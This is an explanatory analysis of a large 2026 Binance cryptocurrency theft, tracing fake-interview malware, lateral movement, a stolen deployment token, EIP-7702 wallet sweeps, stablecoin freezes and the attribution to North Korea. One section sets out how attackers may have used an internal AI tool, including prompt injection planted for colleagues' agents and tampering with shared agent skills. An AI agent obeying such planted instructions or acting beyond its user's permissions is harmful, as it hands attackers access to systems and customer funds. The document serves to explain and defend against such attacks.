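Endpoint protection also watches for suspicious behaviour, and this malware replaced a trusted tool, started a shell and connected to an unfamiliar server. That might well have set off an alert on an accountant's computer, but legitimate software does all of these things on a programmer's. Package managers replace tools during updates, pyenv normally works through a shell, and many programs that developers use download something from the internet. Security software that raised an alarm each time would be unbearable. Reguly told Muncaster that developers' laptops are among the hardest devices to lock down without getting in the way of the work.

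So the failure is only weak evidence that Binance had bought a bad product or set it up carelessly, since many other companies would probably have missed the same malware. It is also only weak evidence that nobody could have caught it, though the term "zero-day" tends to give that impression. Outsiders don't know which product Binance used or how strict its settings were, and the software may have recorded something odd that nobody followed up.

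Binance also had reason to expect this. In July, its chief security officer, Jimmy Su, described how malicious tests for developers get past antivirus tools, according to Basis Desk's *Binance CSO Foreshadowed Fake-Interview Breach* (2026). The site labels its articles as AI-generated, so Su's exact words are worth checking. If the summary is right, the company's top security official had publicly described the method about two months before it worked on one of his colleagues. This doesn't show whether the warning reached Engineer B, or whether Binance had a rule against running interview tests on work computers.

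The attackers had between 20 days and seven weeks on Engineer B's computer before they moved on to his colleagues, depending on when in September he downloaded the assignment. Failing to detect the malware for that long is harder to excuse than missing it at first. Security software may not recognise a new program on the day it arrives, but the malware had to communicate with the attackers, and a company can monitor its own network for unusual connections even when the software on a laptop detects nothing. Deleting files from the laptop wouldn't have erased records that Binance kept elsewhere. Binance hasn't explained why nobody noticed during those weeks, or what the attackers were doing until 20 October.

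## 20 October: from one engineer's computer to two others

By 20 October the attackers had been on Engineer B's computer for weeks, but he evidently didn't have access to Binance's wallets. That day they took over the computers of two people who did. Security specialists call this lateral movement, which means using one compromised machine to reach others in the same organisation.

Attackers usually need to move from one computer to another because the employee they trick rarely has the access they want. This also tends to be easier than breaking in from outside, since a company's systems restrict an employee's computer less than a stranger's. An intruder typically searches the first computer for saved passwords, tokens and services the owner is still signed in to, then uses them to try to get into other systems.

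It is harder for an intruder to get from one laptop to another than from a laptop to a server. Servers are built to take requests from other machines, but an engineer's laptop rarely needs to accept commands from a colleague's. The intruder therefore looks for an intermediary that both laptops already trust, such as the software an IT department uses to install updates on everyone's computer. At Binance, the intermediary seems to have been an AI tool.

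### What Binance has disclosed

Binance says the attackers used Engineer B's computer and an internal AI tool to gain control of Engineer A's and Engineer C's computers. They found a deployment token on Engineer A's computer and used it in the theft nine days later. Little else is known about this step.

The attackers appear to have chosen those two computers deliberately. Only a limited number of Binance's engineers had direct access to wallets, according to a person familiar with the hack cited in *Binance: Hackers used fake job interview to compromise computers in attack*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The attackers got into the computers of two people who worked on the wallets, and Binance doesn't mention any others.

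"Control" here could mean using the whole machine as if sitting in front of it, or only running certain commands. The attackers probably had fairly complete control of Engineer C's computer, because they signed in to it remotely on 29 October, according to 界面新闻's *假招聘、恶意软件、内部AI工具被黑，币安披露“史上最大加密货币劫案”细节* (2026), a Chinese news report. What the AI tool did on 20 October may well have helped them set up a way in that they could use later without it.

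Nothing published suggests that Binance noticed during those nine days. Engineer A was by then using the replacement for the computer infected in June, so hackers had got into two of the engineer's computers in about four months. Binance hasn't said whether endpoint protection raised an alert on either of the computers taken over in October.

Binance hasn't named the AI tool either. 凤凰网's retelling of the Reuters story notes that Reuters gives neither the tool's name nor a full account of what it did. Binance had several AI tools that could have been the one involved. In a press release from before the theft, it put internal adoption of a tool called Clawbot at about 72% and of another, Hexa, at around 57%. A Binance job advert from before the theft asked for someone to write "skills", which are reusable add-ons, for "hundreds of agents across the org". An agent is an AI system that can take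 actions, such as editing files or running commands, as well as answer questions. Another advert, *Senior AI Engineer (Engineering Productivity)*, describes agents for internal work "from coding to deployment to incident response".

Nobody has published anything that connects Clawbot or Hexa with the theft, though Clawbot is easy to suspect because so many employees used it. The adverts describe work that Binance wanted done, which may differ from what was running in October.

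### How the attackers might have used the tool

In its account of 20 October, Binance says the attackers used an AI tool, which could mean that the tool worked as designed. But its list of the attackers' techniques includes "compromised internal AI tooling", which sounds as if they had broken into the tool or altered it. Companies use "compromised" loosely, so the word is only weak evidence that they did. At least four explanations fit Binance's wording, but all of them are inferences.

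**The attackers may have used the AI tool through Engineer B's account.** He was probably signed in to it on his laptop, so whoever controlled the laptop could send requests in his name or copy his credentials. If the tool then ran commands on two colleagues' computers, either Binance allowed ordinary engineers to do that, or the tool didn't check whether the person asking was allowed to. Security specialists call the second mistake a "confused deputy", a program that uses its own permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. In either case the fault would lie in the permissions and the AI would hardly matter, because a web form with the same powers would have been just as dangerous.

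**The attackers may have planted instructions for AI agents to read.** A language model receives both its instructions and the material it is working on as text, and it can't always tell them apart. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in a document, a support ticket or a code comment, and the model may follow it. From Engineer B's computer, the attackers could have left instructions where Engineers A and C's AI agents would read them. Those agents would then have acted with A's and C's permissions, so the attack could have succeeded even if every permission check worked correctly. This would be the most worrying explanation for other companies, because the weakness would be in the model itself and correcting the permissions wouldn't remove it.

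**The attackers may have tampered with the internal AI tool.** The shared skills in the job advert show how this could work. If hundreds of agents use the same add-on, someone who can alter it can get their own code or instructions into all of them. This explanation best fits the phrase "compromised internal AI tooling". It would also make this a real supply chain attack, carried out inside the company, whereas the June download probably wasn't one. It would mean that Binance had too few checks on who could change the tool. However, such a change should have affected far more than two computers, though attackers who wanted to stay hidden could have written it to act only on the two they had chosen.

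**The attackers may have used an AI assistant as a guide.** Many companies have one that searches internal documents and messages. The attackers could have asked it who looked after the wallets, how that team put software on the servers and where the team kept its credentials, and then reached the two computers by some ordinary method. The assistant itself would never have accessed either computer. The main mistake would have been letting it show an engineer far more than he needed to know.

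The first explanation is probably the best guess, but not by much. It requires the least of the attackers, who already had Engineer B's computer, and it is the most natural reading of the phrase "used an internal AI tool". More than one explanation could also be true. For example, the attackers may have used the tool first to find the right people and then to reach their machines.

Binance's repairs don't help much in choosing between them. 界面新闻 reports that Binance rebuilt the affected AI tools and its access-control systems. But Binance says it rebuilt or replaced all the systems on the attackers' route, so it would probably have rebuilt these even if the permissions weren't at fault.

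Binance may well know which of the four kinds of failure this was. If it kept the tool's logs, it should be able to see which account made each request, what text the model was given and which commands ran. Its worry about helping other attackers is a fair reason to withhold the exact steps, but a weaker reason to withhold the general kind of failure. Attackers already know about all four kinds, and many companies now run similar tools and would like to know which kind to worry about.

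### Why a shared AI tool extends an attacker's reach

Taking over Engineer B's computer would normally have given the attackers only his own access. An AI agent that can do things its user can't would give an attacker more access than the user has.

Agents often have broad access because they aren't much use without it. To find out why a program failed on a server, an agent may have to read logs, look through code and run commands, and the company has to give it credentials for all of that. An agent that does this for many teams may end up with more access than any single employee has.

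Suppose a company has 1,000 engineers and an AI tool that lets any of them run commands on any other's computer. Each engineer's account then gives access to 999 other computers, which creates 999,000 routes between engineers where there were hardly any before. If one engineer makes a mistake, an attacker can choose the most valuable target among the rest. Binance probably didn't build anything quite so open, but the attackers needed only two of those routes.

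For decades, companies have had software that can act on every employee's computer, and intruders have always wanted control of it. Usually only a handful of administrators can give it commands, and the company can watch those few accounts closely. An AI tool is different because the company wants everyone to use it. Binance's press release presents 72% adoption as a success, and it may have been one for getting work done, but it also meant that an attacker could reach the tool through most of the staff.

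Misuse of an agent is also harder to notice. Software that installs updates does a few predictable things, so an odd command stands out. An agent asked to fix a bug might search through files, install a package and run a script, all within a minute, and an intruder would do much the same. Endpoint protection has a similar problem with programmers' laptops.

All of this depends on how the company sets up the tool. If an agent can do only what its user could already do, and only on that user's computer, an attacker who steals the account gains little beyond convenience. So the permissions of Binance's tool matter more than how capable its model was, and Binance hasn't said what those permissions were.

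### The token on Engineer A's computer

In June, Binance "rotated all related credentials" after finding malware on Engineer A's computer. In October, the attackers found a token on the same computer that could be used to start software on the company's servers, so the rotation may have failed.

Engineer A still worked in Wallet DevOps and presumably still had to start containers, so the replacement computer would soon have held a new token. Rotating the old token would not have stopped a thief from copying the new one from the same place. This is the most likely explanation, and it would mean that Binance did what it said it did.

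Binance may also have missed this token when it rotated "all related credentials" in June. Engineers leave credentials in settings files, old scripts and notes to themselves, so some are easy to overlook. Engineer A could have copied the forgotten token to the new computer along with other files. But the June malware may well have stolen the token too, in which case the attackers would have had little reason to go back for it in October.

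Or the token may not have existed in June, and Engineer A could have received it over the summer for a new project. It could also have belonged to the whole team and never been on the list of one engineer's credentials.

Binance doesn't say which of these is right, or acknowledge that there is anything to explain. It also hasn't said when the token was issued or when it was due to expire. Companies can issue tokens that stop working after a few hours. If the attackers copied this one on 20 October, it still worked nine days later, which is a long time for such a powerful token. They may have copied it later, since there is no sign that they lost control of Engineer A's computer in the meantime. The token also worked from Engineer C's computer, so Binance apparently hadn't tied it to Engineer A's.

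Those details matter more than whether the June rotation was complete. Even a complete rotation would have given Engineer A a new token with the same powers on the same kind of laptop, and the attackers could have taken that one instead. Cabral (2026), in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn*, reports that after the theft Binance decommissioned credentials connected with the affected engineers, which suggests that it withdrew them altogether rather than replacing them. Binance will still have had to give some engineer or system the power to put wallet software on the servers.

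### Did an AI plan or carry out the theft?

No published evidence shows that one did. Makhana Mornings' *Binance’s incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026), an article from a small news site, is one of the few to state explicitly that Binance's findings don't establish this.

The AI tool helped the attackers with one step, nine days before any money moved, but much of the coverage gives it a bigger part than Binance does. In one version of the Jerusalem Post's headline for an interview about the theft, the hackers turned "Binance's own internal AI into a weapon". Constantin begins her account of Binance's findings by writing that the attackers used the tool "to take control of the exchange's wallets". Further down, she writes that they used the tool to get into two developers' computers and stolen credentials to get into the signing service, which matches Binance's account.

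The expert in that interview, Ori Segal, was more careful than the headline. Segal, the chief executive of the security company Cybore, spoke to The Jerusalem Post for *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* two weeks after the theft. He said the new thing was "not that the attacker had AI" but that the victim had it. He described everything else as classic technique, including the poisoned package manager, the fake recruiter, the reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission, and said that "none of it required a model."

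Cybore makes a system that detects suspicious activity during Zoom calls, so Segal benefits when people worry about fake interviews. But his main point was about AI tools inside companies, which his product doesn't address, and it agrees with what Binance has published. He also called this the first large incident to publicly raise the question of what attackers can do with a company's own AI. That is hard to check, because few companies describe a break-in in this much detail. The incident would also be less new than it sounds if the attackers just signed in as Engineer B and used permissions that were too broad, because companies have long made the mistake of granting such permissions, and can make it with any software.

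Other warnings concern attackers' use of AI. Constantin (2026), in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*, reports that security experts believe North Korean hackers use AI to research their targets and to deceive people. The headline presents this belief as fact. The attackers could have used AI to search job platforms for people who mentioned Binance, or to write the fake project director's messages. But the article appeared on 2 November, a day before Binance told the public about the interviews.

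In *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were*, Landymore (2026) guesses that AI may have produced the personal photos and videos that the fake interviewer shared, but says that Binance's report leaves this unclear.

Binance would find it hard to tell whether the attackers had used AI. A message from a language model looks much like one from a fluent writer, and a command arriving on a hacked laptop doesn't show who or what wrote it. Investigators might find hints, such as malware that contacts an AI service, but Binance hasn't reported any. By late 2026 so many people used AI for research and programming that it would be surprising if a well-organised group of thieves had used none. That is a guess, and even if it is right, it doesn't mean that an AI chose the target or ran the operation.

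The speed of the theft isn't evidence of AI either. A person couldn't easily move all the XRP by hand in four minutes, but an ordinary script could, and Binance says the attackers ran a script.

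## 29 October: how the access became a $6.34 billion theft

On the morning of 29 October, the attackers controlled Engineer C's computer and could probably already use Engineer A's deployment token. They had also begun preparing on Ethereum, the blockchain that ether (ETH) runs on, where anyone could have seen the activity.

*How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026) reconstructs about 37 hours of preparation from public records. The attackers paid their fees with money from Tornado Cash, a service that mixes people's coins to hide where they came from. They wrote a contract (a program that runs on the blockchain) that only they could operate and that sent everything in a wallet to an address they chose. Then they rehearsed on three wallets of their own. FintecDaily's *深度复盘币安 55 亿美元被盗案* (2026), a Chinese version of an analysis by the security company Blockaid, reports that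 they moved $2 to $6 in each rehearsal and put the final contract on Ethereum at 15:59 UTC.

That was more than an hour before the window Binance gives for the sign-in to Engineer C's computer. The attackers must already have been fairly confident that Binance's systems would sign what they needed. They could have learned this during their nine days on the computers of two people who worked on the wallets.

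### The sign-in and the first transfers

Between 17:15 and 19:56 the attackers signed in to Engineer C's computer, started a container with the credentials stolen from Engineer A, and ran their script. Markovic writes that they used Engineer A's credentials to sign in, but Binance, as quoted by Muncaster, links the credentials to the container, which makes more sense for a deployment token. Onchain Diary puts the sign-in at 20:05, but the first coins left in that same minute, so the attackers would have had no time to start the container.

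The three steps took two hours and 41 minutes, though a prepared attacker could finish them quickly. Binance doesn't explain the delay. The attackers may have had trouble getting the container to work, or may have been checking which wallets they could reach.

From 20:05 to 20:09, five hot wallets sent 233.46 million XRP to an address the attackers controlled. Other wallets sent about 970,500 SOL, the coin of the Solana blockchain, and 44.2 million OP, the token of Optimism, a network built on top of Ethereum. Binance then received an internal alert about large transfers and started investigating, but 18,270 bitcoin left the exchange after that.

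Binance gives no time for the alert, so it is unclear whether staff had any warning before the largest single transfer of the night, at 20:24. If Binance's account is in strict order, the alert came before the attackers took the bitcoin and before they took over Binance's biggest Ethereum wallet at 20:20, which gave staff at least three or four minutes' warning. But Blockaid places the transfer of 44.2 million OP a few minutes after the largest transfer. If Blockaid is right, either the alert also came too late to help or Binance's list isn't in strict order. The earlier alert is somewhat more likely, because Donnelly, like Binance, puts Optimism among the early transfers.

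Even so, someone had only a few minutes to see the alert, decide that it wasn't a mistake or a large internal transfer, and shut off a system that pays customers around the clock.

### Why the signing service accepted the requests

The attackers' requests came from a container on Binance's servers, as legitimate requests would. They bypassed the checks that ordinary withdrawals go through, so only checks inside the signing service could have stopped them.

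Binance hasn't published which checks the signing service itself makes. It says it is reviewing "signing policy coverage", which suggests that the service had some rules but they didn't cover these transactions. For example, a rule might limit the size of customer withdrawals but not apply to transfers that look like Binance moving money between its own wallets.

This also explains why suspending withdrawals didn't end the theft. The suspension stopped Binance's systems from accepting customers' requests and passing them on for signing, but the attackers were sending their own requests directly to the signing system.

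Blockaid published an analysis within hours that assumed the attackers had stolen the wallets' private keys. Binance denies this, and the spread of the theft fits Binance's account better. The attackers took coins from more than a dozen wallets on at least eight blockchains, mostly within about half an hour. They would have needed to steal many keys to do this, whereas one signing service could plausibly have served all of these wallets.

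### Fifty signatures for one wallet

The attackers took the bitcoin and XRP with ordinary payments, but they used a more unusual method for the wallet publicly known as Binance 14, the company's largest Ethereum hot wallet.

An ordinary Ethereum account has a private key, while a contract account has no key and follows a program. EIP-7702 (Ethereum Improvement Proposal 7702), which Ethereum adopted in May 2025, lets an ordinary account behave like a contract. This has harmless uses, such as combining ten payments into one transaction or letting somebody else pay the fee.

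Under the Ethereum specification, the owner signs a short authorisation that names a contract, the blockchain on which the authorisation applies, and the account's current transaction number. Anybody can then submit the signed authorisation to Ethereum. If the signature is valid and the number is correct, Ethereum stores a pointer to the contract in the owner's account. From then on, when someone calls the account, the contract's program runs with full use of the account's coins. A contract can restrict who is able to use it, and this one accepted calls only from the attackers.

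The pointer doesn't expire. To remove it, the owner has to sign another authorisation that names the "zero address", which is all zeros and stands for no contract. Moving the key to safer equipment doesn't remove the pointer, because it belongs to the account. The key still works for ordinary payments, and Binance 14 kept sending payments to customers while the attackers controlled it.

An authorisation takes effect only if it carries the account's current transaction number, which Ethereum programmers call a nonce. The number goes up by one with every transaction the account sends, and Binance 14 was sending them constantly, so the attackers could not easily predict it. They got the signing service to sign fifty authorisations with consecutive numbers, and submitted them all in one transaction at 20:20:59. Only the one with the 35th number in the series worked.

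The fifty signatures were all attempts at the same thing on one wallet. Binance describes them as "50 signing transactions", and Greig writes of fifty other transactions that enabled the $6.34 billion theft. This wording wrongly suggests that the money left in fifty instalments.

At 20:24:23 the attackers called their contract. In one transaction it sent them about 167,000 ETH and 63 kinds of token, including 1.6 billion USDT, a stablecoin meant to stay worth one dollar. Donnelly puts the total at about $2.53 billion. The wallet had exactly 1 ETH left.

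Binance says the attackers obtained "partial execution rights" over this wallet. The term is defensible because the contract couldn't produce new signatures or move coins on other blockchains, but it is an odd description of rights that let someone empty the wallet all at once.

An authorisation let the attackers move everything in the wallet at the same moment and come back for more without the signing service. These advantages mattered more than the one Donnelly gives, which is that taking Binance 14's 64 different assets one at a time would have needed 64 signatures, each with a chance of being noticed. The attackers asked for fifty signatures anyway, so the saving was small. The requests may also have been less likely to set off an alarm, because an authorisation contains no amount and no recipient for the money.

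The attackers came back. Binance 14 could move money out of a separate account holding USDC, another dollar stablecoin. At 20:41 they used it to take 780 million USDC, and then another 43 million. At 21:29 Binance posted that user funds were safe. At 21:44 the attackers emptied Binance 14 again, taking 200 million USDT and 13 other tokens that had arrived since the first sweep.

Security companies were already worried about thefts involving EIP-7702, though much smaller ones. Blockaid had confirmed four in the first half of 2026, with combined losses of about $1.08 million, and had predicted that a single theft would exceed $1 million before the end of the year.

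### Do the sums add up?

Greig puts the first transfers at almost $400 million and the bitcoin at $1.4 billion, which leaves about $4.5 billion of the $6.34 billion for everything else.

The first two figures are believable. At $1.4 billion, the 18,270 bitcoin would be worth about $76,600 each. The Defiant's *Binance Attacker Splits $292 Million in XRP Across Six Wallets* (2026) values the XRP at about $1.25 a coin on 2 November, though the price may have been slightly different on the night of the theft. That leaves roughly $0.1 billion for the SOL and OP.

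The remaining $4.5 billion can be checked against the transfers that Donnelly and Blockaid found on the blockchains.

| What left Binance | Approximate value |
|---|---|
| XRP, SOL and OP | almost $0.4 billion |
| 18,270 bitcoin | $1.4 billion |
| 612.7 million USDT on the Tron blockchain | $0.61 billion |
| First sweep of Binance 14, 20:24 | $2.53 billion |
| 823 million USDC, from 20:41 | $0.82 billion |
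| Second sweep of Binance 14, 21:44 | at least $0.2 billion |
| Everything else | about $0.4 billion |

The last line is the remainder needed to reach $6.34 billion. It has to cover about 28,000 ETH and some tokens that left a second large Ethereum wallet 24 seconds after the first sweep. It also covers transfers from four wallets on the Arbitrum network and four on Avalanche, some coins on the Base network, and the final 2,961.9 ETH.

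Those could easily come to $0.4 billion. About $97 million of that was stablecoins and a token that tracks the price of bitcoin. Subtracting the USDT from the first sweep leaves about $915 million for 167,464 ETH and all the other tokens, so one ETH was worth at most about $5,500, and the roughly 39,400 ETH in the last line at most about $215 million. The rest would be the Arbitrum, Avalanche and Base coins. The total therefore adds up without any large theft that outsiders have missed.

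The table shows that the attackers used EIP-7702 only for the two sweeps and the USDC, about $3.55 billion or 56% of the total, although the coverage gives the impression that it made the whole theft possible. The other $2.8 billion left in ordinary payments signed by Binance's own systems. Without EIP-7702, this would probably still have been the largest cryptocurrency theft on record, and with more signatures the attackers might have taken most of the $3.55 billion too.

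Blockaid's own total was lower, at $5.5 billion or more. It published early and counted six blockchains, leaving out the XRP and Solana transfers.

### Why it took until 00:10 to remove the authorisation

The attackers' authorisation over Binance 14 lasted three hours and 49 minutes. Removing it took one signature, and Binance partly blames the delay on multi-party computation (MPC), which splits the power to sign among several machines.

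In a simplified example, the secret key is 100, and three machines hold shares of 17, 58 and 25. Signing a message means multiplying the key by a number derived from the message, say 3. Each machine multiplies its own share, and the results, 51, 174 and 75, add up to 300. This equals 100 times 3, but no machine ever held the whole key. Real systems create the shares separately, so that the whole key never exists anywhere, and mix in random numbers so that nobody can work backwards from the result. The signatures that Bitcoin and Ethereum use need more complicated arithmetic and several rounds of messages between the machines, but the finished signature looks like any other.

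To sign the removal, Binance's staff had to work out during the attack how to get the machines to sign an unusual kind of message together. Greig reports that the company lost valuable time as a result. If Binance had held an ordinary key, a trusted employee could in principle have fetched it from a safe, put it into a standard tool and signed the removal within minutes.

This is true, but it can't be the whole explanation. The attackers had just got fifty authorisations of this type signed for the same wallet, presumably by the same machines, and MPC didn't slow them down much. The difference may be that they had written and rehearsed their script beforehand, while Binance had no tool ready for an instruction it had probably never expected to send from a hot wallet.

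Binance's own precautions also made its response harder. It says it shut down hot wallet services, which may have included the ordinary way of requesting a signature. Turning that back on while the attackers might still have access would have been dangerous. Removing the authorisation was also pointless until they had lost that access, because they could have had another one signed. Binance doesn't say how much of the delay came from MPC and how much from these precautions.

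Most of the money had gone by 20:25, before any procedure could have helped, so the delay affected only a smaller part of the loss. After the first sweep, the attackers used their control of Binance 14 to take a little over $1 billion more. To save the USDC, Binance would have had to remove the authorisation within 17 minutes of the first sweep, but Circle, which issues USDC, froze the coins anyway.

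The $200 million in the second sweep is harder to excuse, because no signature was needed to stop sending money to a wallet the attackers controlled. EconoTimes reports that Binance at first kept deposits open when it suspended withdrawals. An exchange normally gives each customer a separate deposit address and uses software to gather the coins into a hot wallet. If Binance had paused that gathering or directed it elsewhere, Binance 14 would have held much less at 21:44. Blockaid describes the money as new deposits from outside users, while Donnelly blames Binance's own operations for continuing to send money to the wallet, and they could both be right.

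The last transfer, of 2,961.9 ETH, became final at 23:56, but Binance says it had been broadcast earlier and had been waiting. A signed transaction stays valid while it waits, so the attackers may have lost access to the signing service well before 23:56. At 00:10 Binance used Binance 14's key to sign an authorisation naming the zero address, which removed the pointer. Onchain Diary checked the wallet the following week and found no contract attached.

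### What was frozen

No one can freeze bitcoin, ether or XRP in a thief's wallet, but a company that issues a stablecoin can add the wallet's address to a blocklist, which stops the thief from sending that stablecoin.

The times in this paragraph come from Chowdhary (2026), *How Binance, Tether and Circle froze $2.3 billion in an hour*, and are converted to UTC. At 20:38 Taylor Monahan, a researcher with the security group SEAL, became suspicious and contacted Tether, which issues USDT. Tether and Circle started freezing tokens less than half an hour later. Binance publicly acknowledged a "potential security issue" at 21:15. At 21:18 Circle's chief executive announced that the company had frozen more than $800 million, and about seven minutes later Tether's chief executive announced that it had frozen more than $1.5 billion.

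Monahan, a researcher outside Binance, seems to have prompted the freezes. According to Chowdhary, Monahan reached Tether 37 minutes before Binance said anything publicly. Binance says it coordinated with partners to freeze tokens, and it may have contacted the issuers too.

Circle seems to have frozen all the stolen USDC. The attackers took 823 million, and Onchain Diary found 823 million still at the receiving address eight days later. Tether acted too late to freeze all the stolen USDT. At least 1.67 billion USDT reached that address on Ethereum, and 1.175 billion was still there, so the attackers moved out roughly half a billion dollars or more in the about 40 minutes they had before the freeze.

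Binance put the frozen total at about $3 billion in its notice of 30 October and about $2.85 billion on 3 November. The lower figure probably reflects more careful counting and changes in prices. There is no sign that anyone released frozen money between those dates, and the stablecoins that Onchain Diary checked hadn't moved.

Freezing the money doesn't by itself return it to Binance. An issuer can stop the thief from spending a token, but it must then settle who owns the token before giving the value to somebody else, which can involve courts and the police.

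### What Binance replaced

Customers' balances depended on Binance buying new coins, whether or not anyone caught the thieves. In an update on 31 October, Binance (2026) said it had set aside more than $6.34 billion and replaced 90% of the missing assets, up from about 80% in its previous update. It had started with ten of the main coins, including bitcoin, ether and XRP. The remaining 10% was in less widely traded tokens, which are harder to buy quickly in large amounts without pushing up the price.

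The money came from Binance's own treasury, an insurance fund for its futures market, and its emergency fund, the Secure Asset Fund for Users (SAFU). Regulations require Binance to keep part of the insurance fund.

*Binance Repays Users After $6.3B Hack, but SAFU Is Half Full* (Brooks, 2026) reports that the emergency fund held about $500 million on 3 December. If "half full" means that it normally holds about $1 billion, the fund paid for only around 8% of the loss. Binance had promised on the night to cover losses "from the SAFU fund and the company's funds", and most of the money evidently came from the company's funds.

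The percentages don't quite match. Binance's 3 November report gives 98% "as of 31 October", but its update that afternoon gave 90%. EconoTimes' *Binance Records $4.72 Billion in Net Withdrawals After Reopening* (2026) still gave 95% on 3 November. Onchain Diary noticed the mismatch and found 98% in a 4 November update, so 31 October is probably a mistake in the report. The mismatch no longer matters much, since Binance had replaced everything by 13 November.

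Anyone who doubted the figures could look at Binance's "proof of reserves", a system that lets customers check that the exchange holds at least as many coins as it owes them. Withdrawals, which Binance began to reopen on 1 November, were a better test. By 3 November Binance had paid out $4.72 billion more than customers put in, which it said was about 3% of the assets on its platform. This doesn't prove that Binance held every coin it owed, but reopening withdrawals would have been a large risk for an exchange that was secretly short of money.

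*Binance lifts crypto withdrawal freeze as '$6.3bn theft recovery complete'* (Cabral, 2026) reported on 27 November that Binance had lifted its freeze on withdrawals and described user assets as "fully backed and accounted for". "Recovery" in the title means that Binance had recovered from the theft, although it had not got the stolen coins back.

### What is still missing

About $3.49 billion of the stolen assets had been neither frozen nor intercepted by 3 November, based on Binance's figures. The blockchain analysis company Elliptic estimated that the attackers still controlled about $3.28 billion, according to EconoTimes. Donnelly had earlier counted $3.33 billion in assets that nobody can freeze. The three figures are roughly consistent, given that bitcoin and ether prices change daily.

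TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance in the Largest Hack* gives a much lower figure, with about $2.7 billion frozen and roughly $2.4 billion still held by the attackers. That leaves over $1.2 billion of TRM's total in neither group. TRM may be counting only coins in addresses it can confidently tie to the attackers. If so, the difference is money that has moved elsewhere, and Binance would still be missing it.

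Binance has borne the full $6.34 billion for now. If it recovers everything frozen on 3 November, its loss will be about $3.5 billion, not counting any change in prices.

The attackers have been moving the rest. They left the XRP at one address for more than three days, then split all but 23.70 XRP among six new wallets. The Defiant points out that Ripple, the company most closely associated with XRP, can't freeze it, so the best remaining chance of recovering it is that an exchange recognises the coins when somebody tries to sell them. Recognising them gets harder as the trail grows. By 3 November, according to Greig, Elliptic and similar firms had followed about 40,000 transactions through some 12,000 wallets on 11 blockchains, and the money was reaching a new wallet every 25 seconds.

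## Who was behind it, and where else fake interviews have been used

White (2026), who writes a newsletter about cryptocurrency, recalls in *It's always North Korea* that within hours of the theft, before blockchain analysts had reported anything, someone suggested that North Korea was behind it. She answered "Very likely." She says this was not a bold guess, because North Korea is behind almost every theft of this size.

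Past cases are a sensible starting point, though some of the statistics need care. *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis attributes almost 90% of the money lost to cryptocurrency hacks in 2026 to North Korea. Chainalysis published that figure after the Binance theft. If it includes the Binance money in North Korea's share, using it as evidence that North Korea took that money would be circular. White's examples avoid this problem because they predate the Binance theft: the exchange Bybit, which lost about $1.5 billion in 2025, and the online game Axie Infinity.

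### The FBI names TraderTraitor

TRM Labs and Chainalysis both blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor within a day, according to *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (Markovic, 2026). Chainalysis published its assessment about thirteen and a half hours after the first coins left Binance. *FBI Says North Korea's TraderTraitor Hacked Binance* (Stone, 2026) reports that TRM Labs had "high confidence" in its assessment.

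The FBI followed on 31 October, saying in an alert that North Korea "was responsible for the theft". It had worked with the US Secret Service and criminal investigators from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency.

TraderTraitor is the US government's name for the group, which Stone says is also known as Jade Sleet, UNC4899 and Slow Pisces. Security companies use their own names for the groups they track, so a reader who sees all four names may think that four groups are involved. News reports often use "Lazarus", a looser term that can cover several North Korean groups.

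The alert lists 628 cryptocurrency addresses: 608 on Ethereum, 19 on Bitcoin and one on Solana. The FBI asked exchanges and other services to block transactions connected with them. The list includes no XRP addresses, although all the stolen XRP was still at one publicly known address that day. The FBI evidently wrote the list to hinder the laundering, and it is a poor record of the crime.

It is also poor evidence of who committed the theft. Anyone can follow the stolen coins to most of these addresses, but an address doesn't identify its owner. As Markovic, Greig and Radcliffe report the alert in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*, the FBI gives its conclusion and describes where the money went, but doesn't explain how it connected the addresses to North Korea. The FBI may have good evidence that it can't publish, such as intercepted messages or information from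 Binance's computers.

In its 30 October notice, Binance named no culprit and said it was working with law enforcement to confirm who the criminals were. According to StepSecurity, Binance's 3 November report cites the FBI for the attribution, so it isn't independent confirmation.

### North Korea's denial

Kim Yo Jong, the sister of North Korea's leader and a senior party official, denied the accusation on 2 November. She called it "absurd" and said it was meant to "damage the international image of the DPRK" (the initials of North Korea's official name). She said North Korea's policy was to "resolutely oppose all sorts of malicious acts in cyberspace".

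Kim also accused the United States itself of taking stolen cryptocurrency. Greig thinks she meant the $15 billion in bitcoin that the US Justice Department seized from accounts allegedly linked to the chairman of a Cambodian conglomerate. That seizure has no bearing on who robbed Binance.

The denial is weak evidence, since North Korea would presumably issue one whether or not its hackers were responsible. In the passages Greig quotes, Kim doesn't dispute any particular finding, but the FBI had published few for her to dispute.

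### What the money trail can prove

Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026) bases its attribution on what happened on the blockchains in the first hours. Some of that activity could have been the work of any thief. The attackers moved $500 million in stablecoins to a wallet used for swapping them into coins that no company can freeze. In nearly 20 minutes they turned $325 million into $285 million worth of ether, a loss of about 12%. Ten minutes later they sent the other $175 million to temporary wallets. Any thief who expected Tether and Circle to freeze the stablecoins might have accepted the $40 million loss.

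The laundering that followed narrows the list of suspects further. Tom Robinson, a co-founder of Elliptic, described it as "on autopilot" and thought it was probably automated under human supervision, rather than run by an AI agent. Pierce Vaughn, an investigator at Chainalysis, told Greig that the procedures were already in place, so the next stage began as soon as a wallet received money. Whoever did this had prepared to launder an enormous sum, and few criminal groups have experience laundering that much.

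But the thieves may not be the ones moving the money. Michael Barnhart, who researches North Korean hacking at the security company DTEX, told Greig that TraderTraitor quickly passes what it steals to Chinese money launderers, for a lump sum or a percentage. After that, he said, analysts who think they are watching North Koreans are "actually just watching Chinese launderers at work." Vaughn and the FBI, however, describe TraderTraitor itself as moving the Binance money.

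This disagreement affects how much the trail can prove. If Barnhart is right, a familiar laundering pattern identifies the launderers, who could have other clients. The pattern would still be some evidence of TraderTraitor's involvement, because Barnhart says the group hands over the money unusually fast for North Korean hackers. The first few hours may also be more informative than the following days, since the thieves were more likely to be moving the coins themselves then.

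The best evidence of this kind would be coins from Binance and coins from an earlier North Korean theft reaching the same privately controlled address. Unrelated thieves rarely share a wallet, though they might use the same launderer. Tracing companies are well placed to find such connections because they have spent years labelling addresses from earlier thefts, but outsiders have to take many of those labels on trust.

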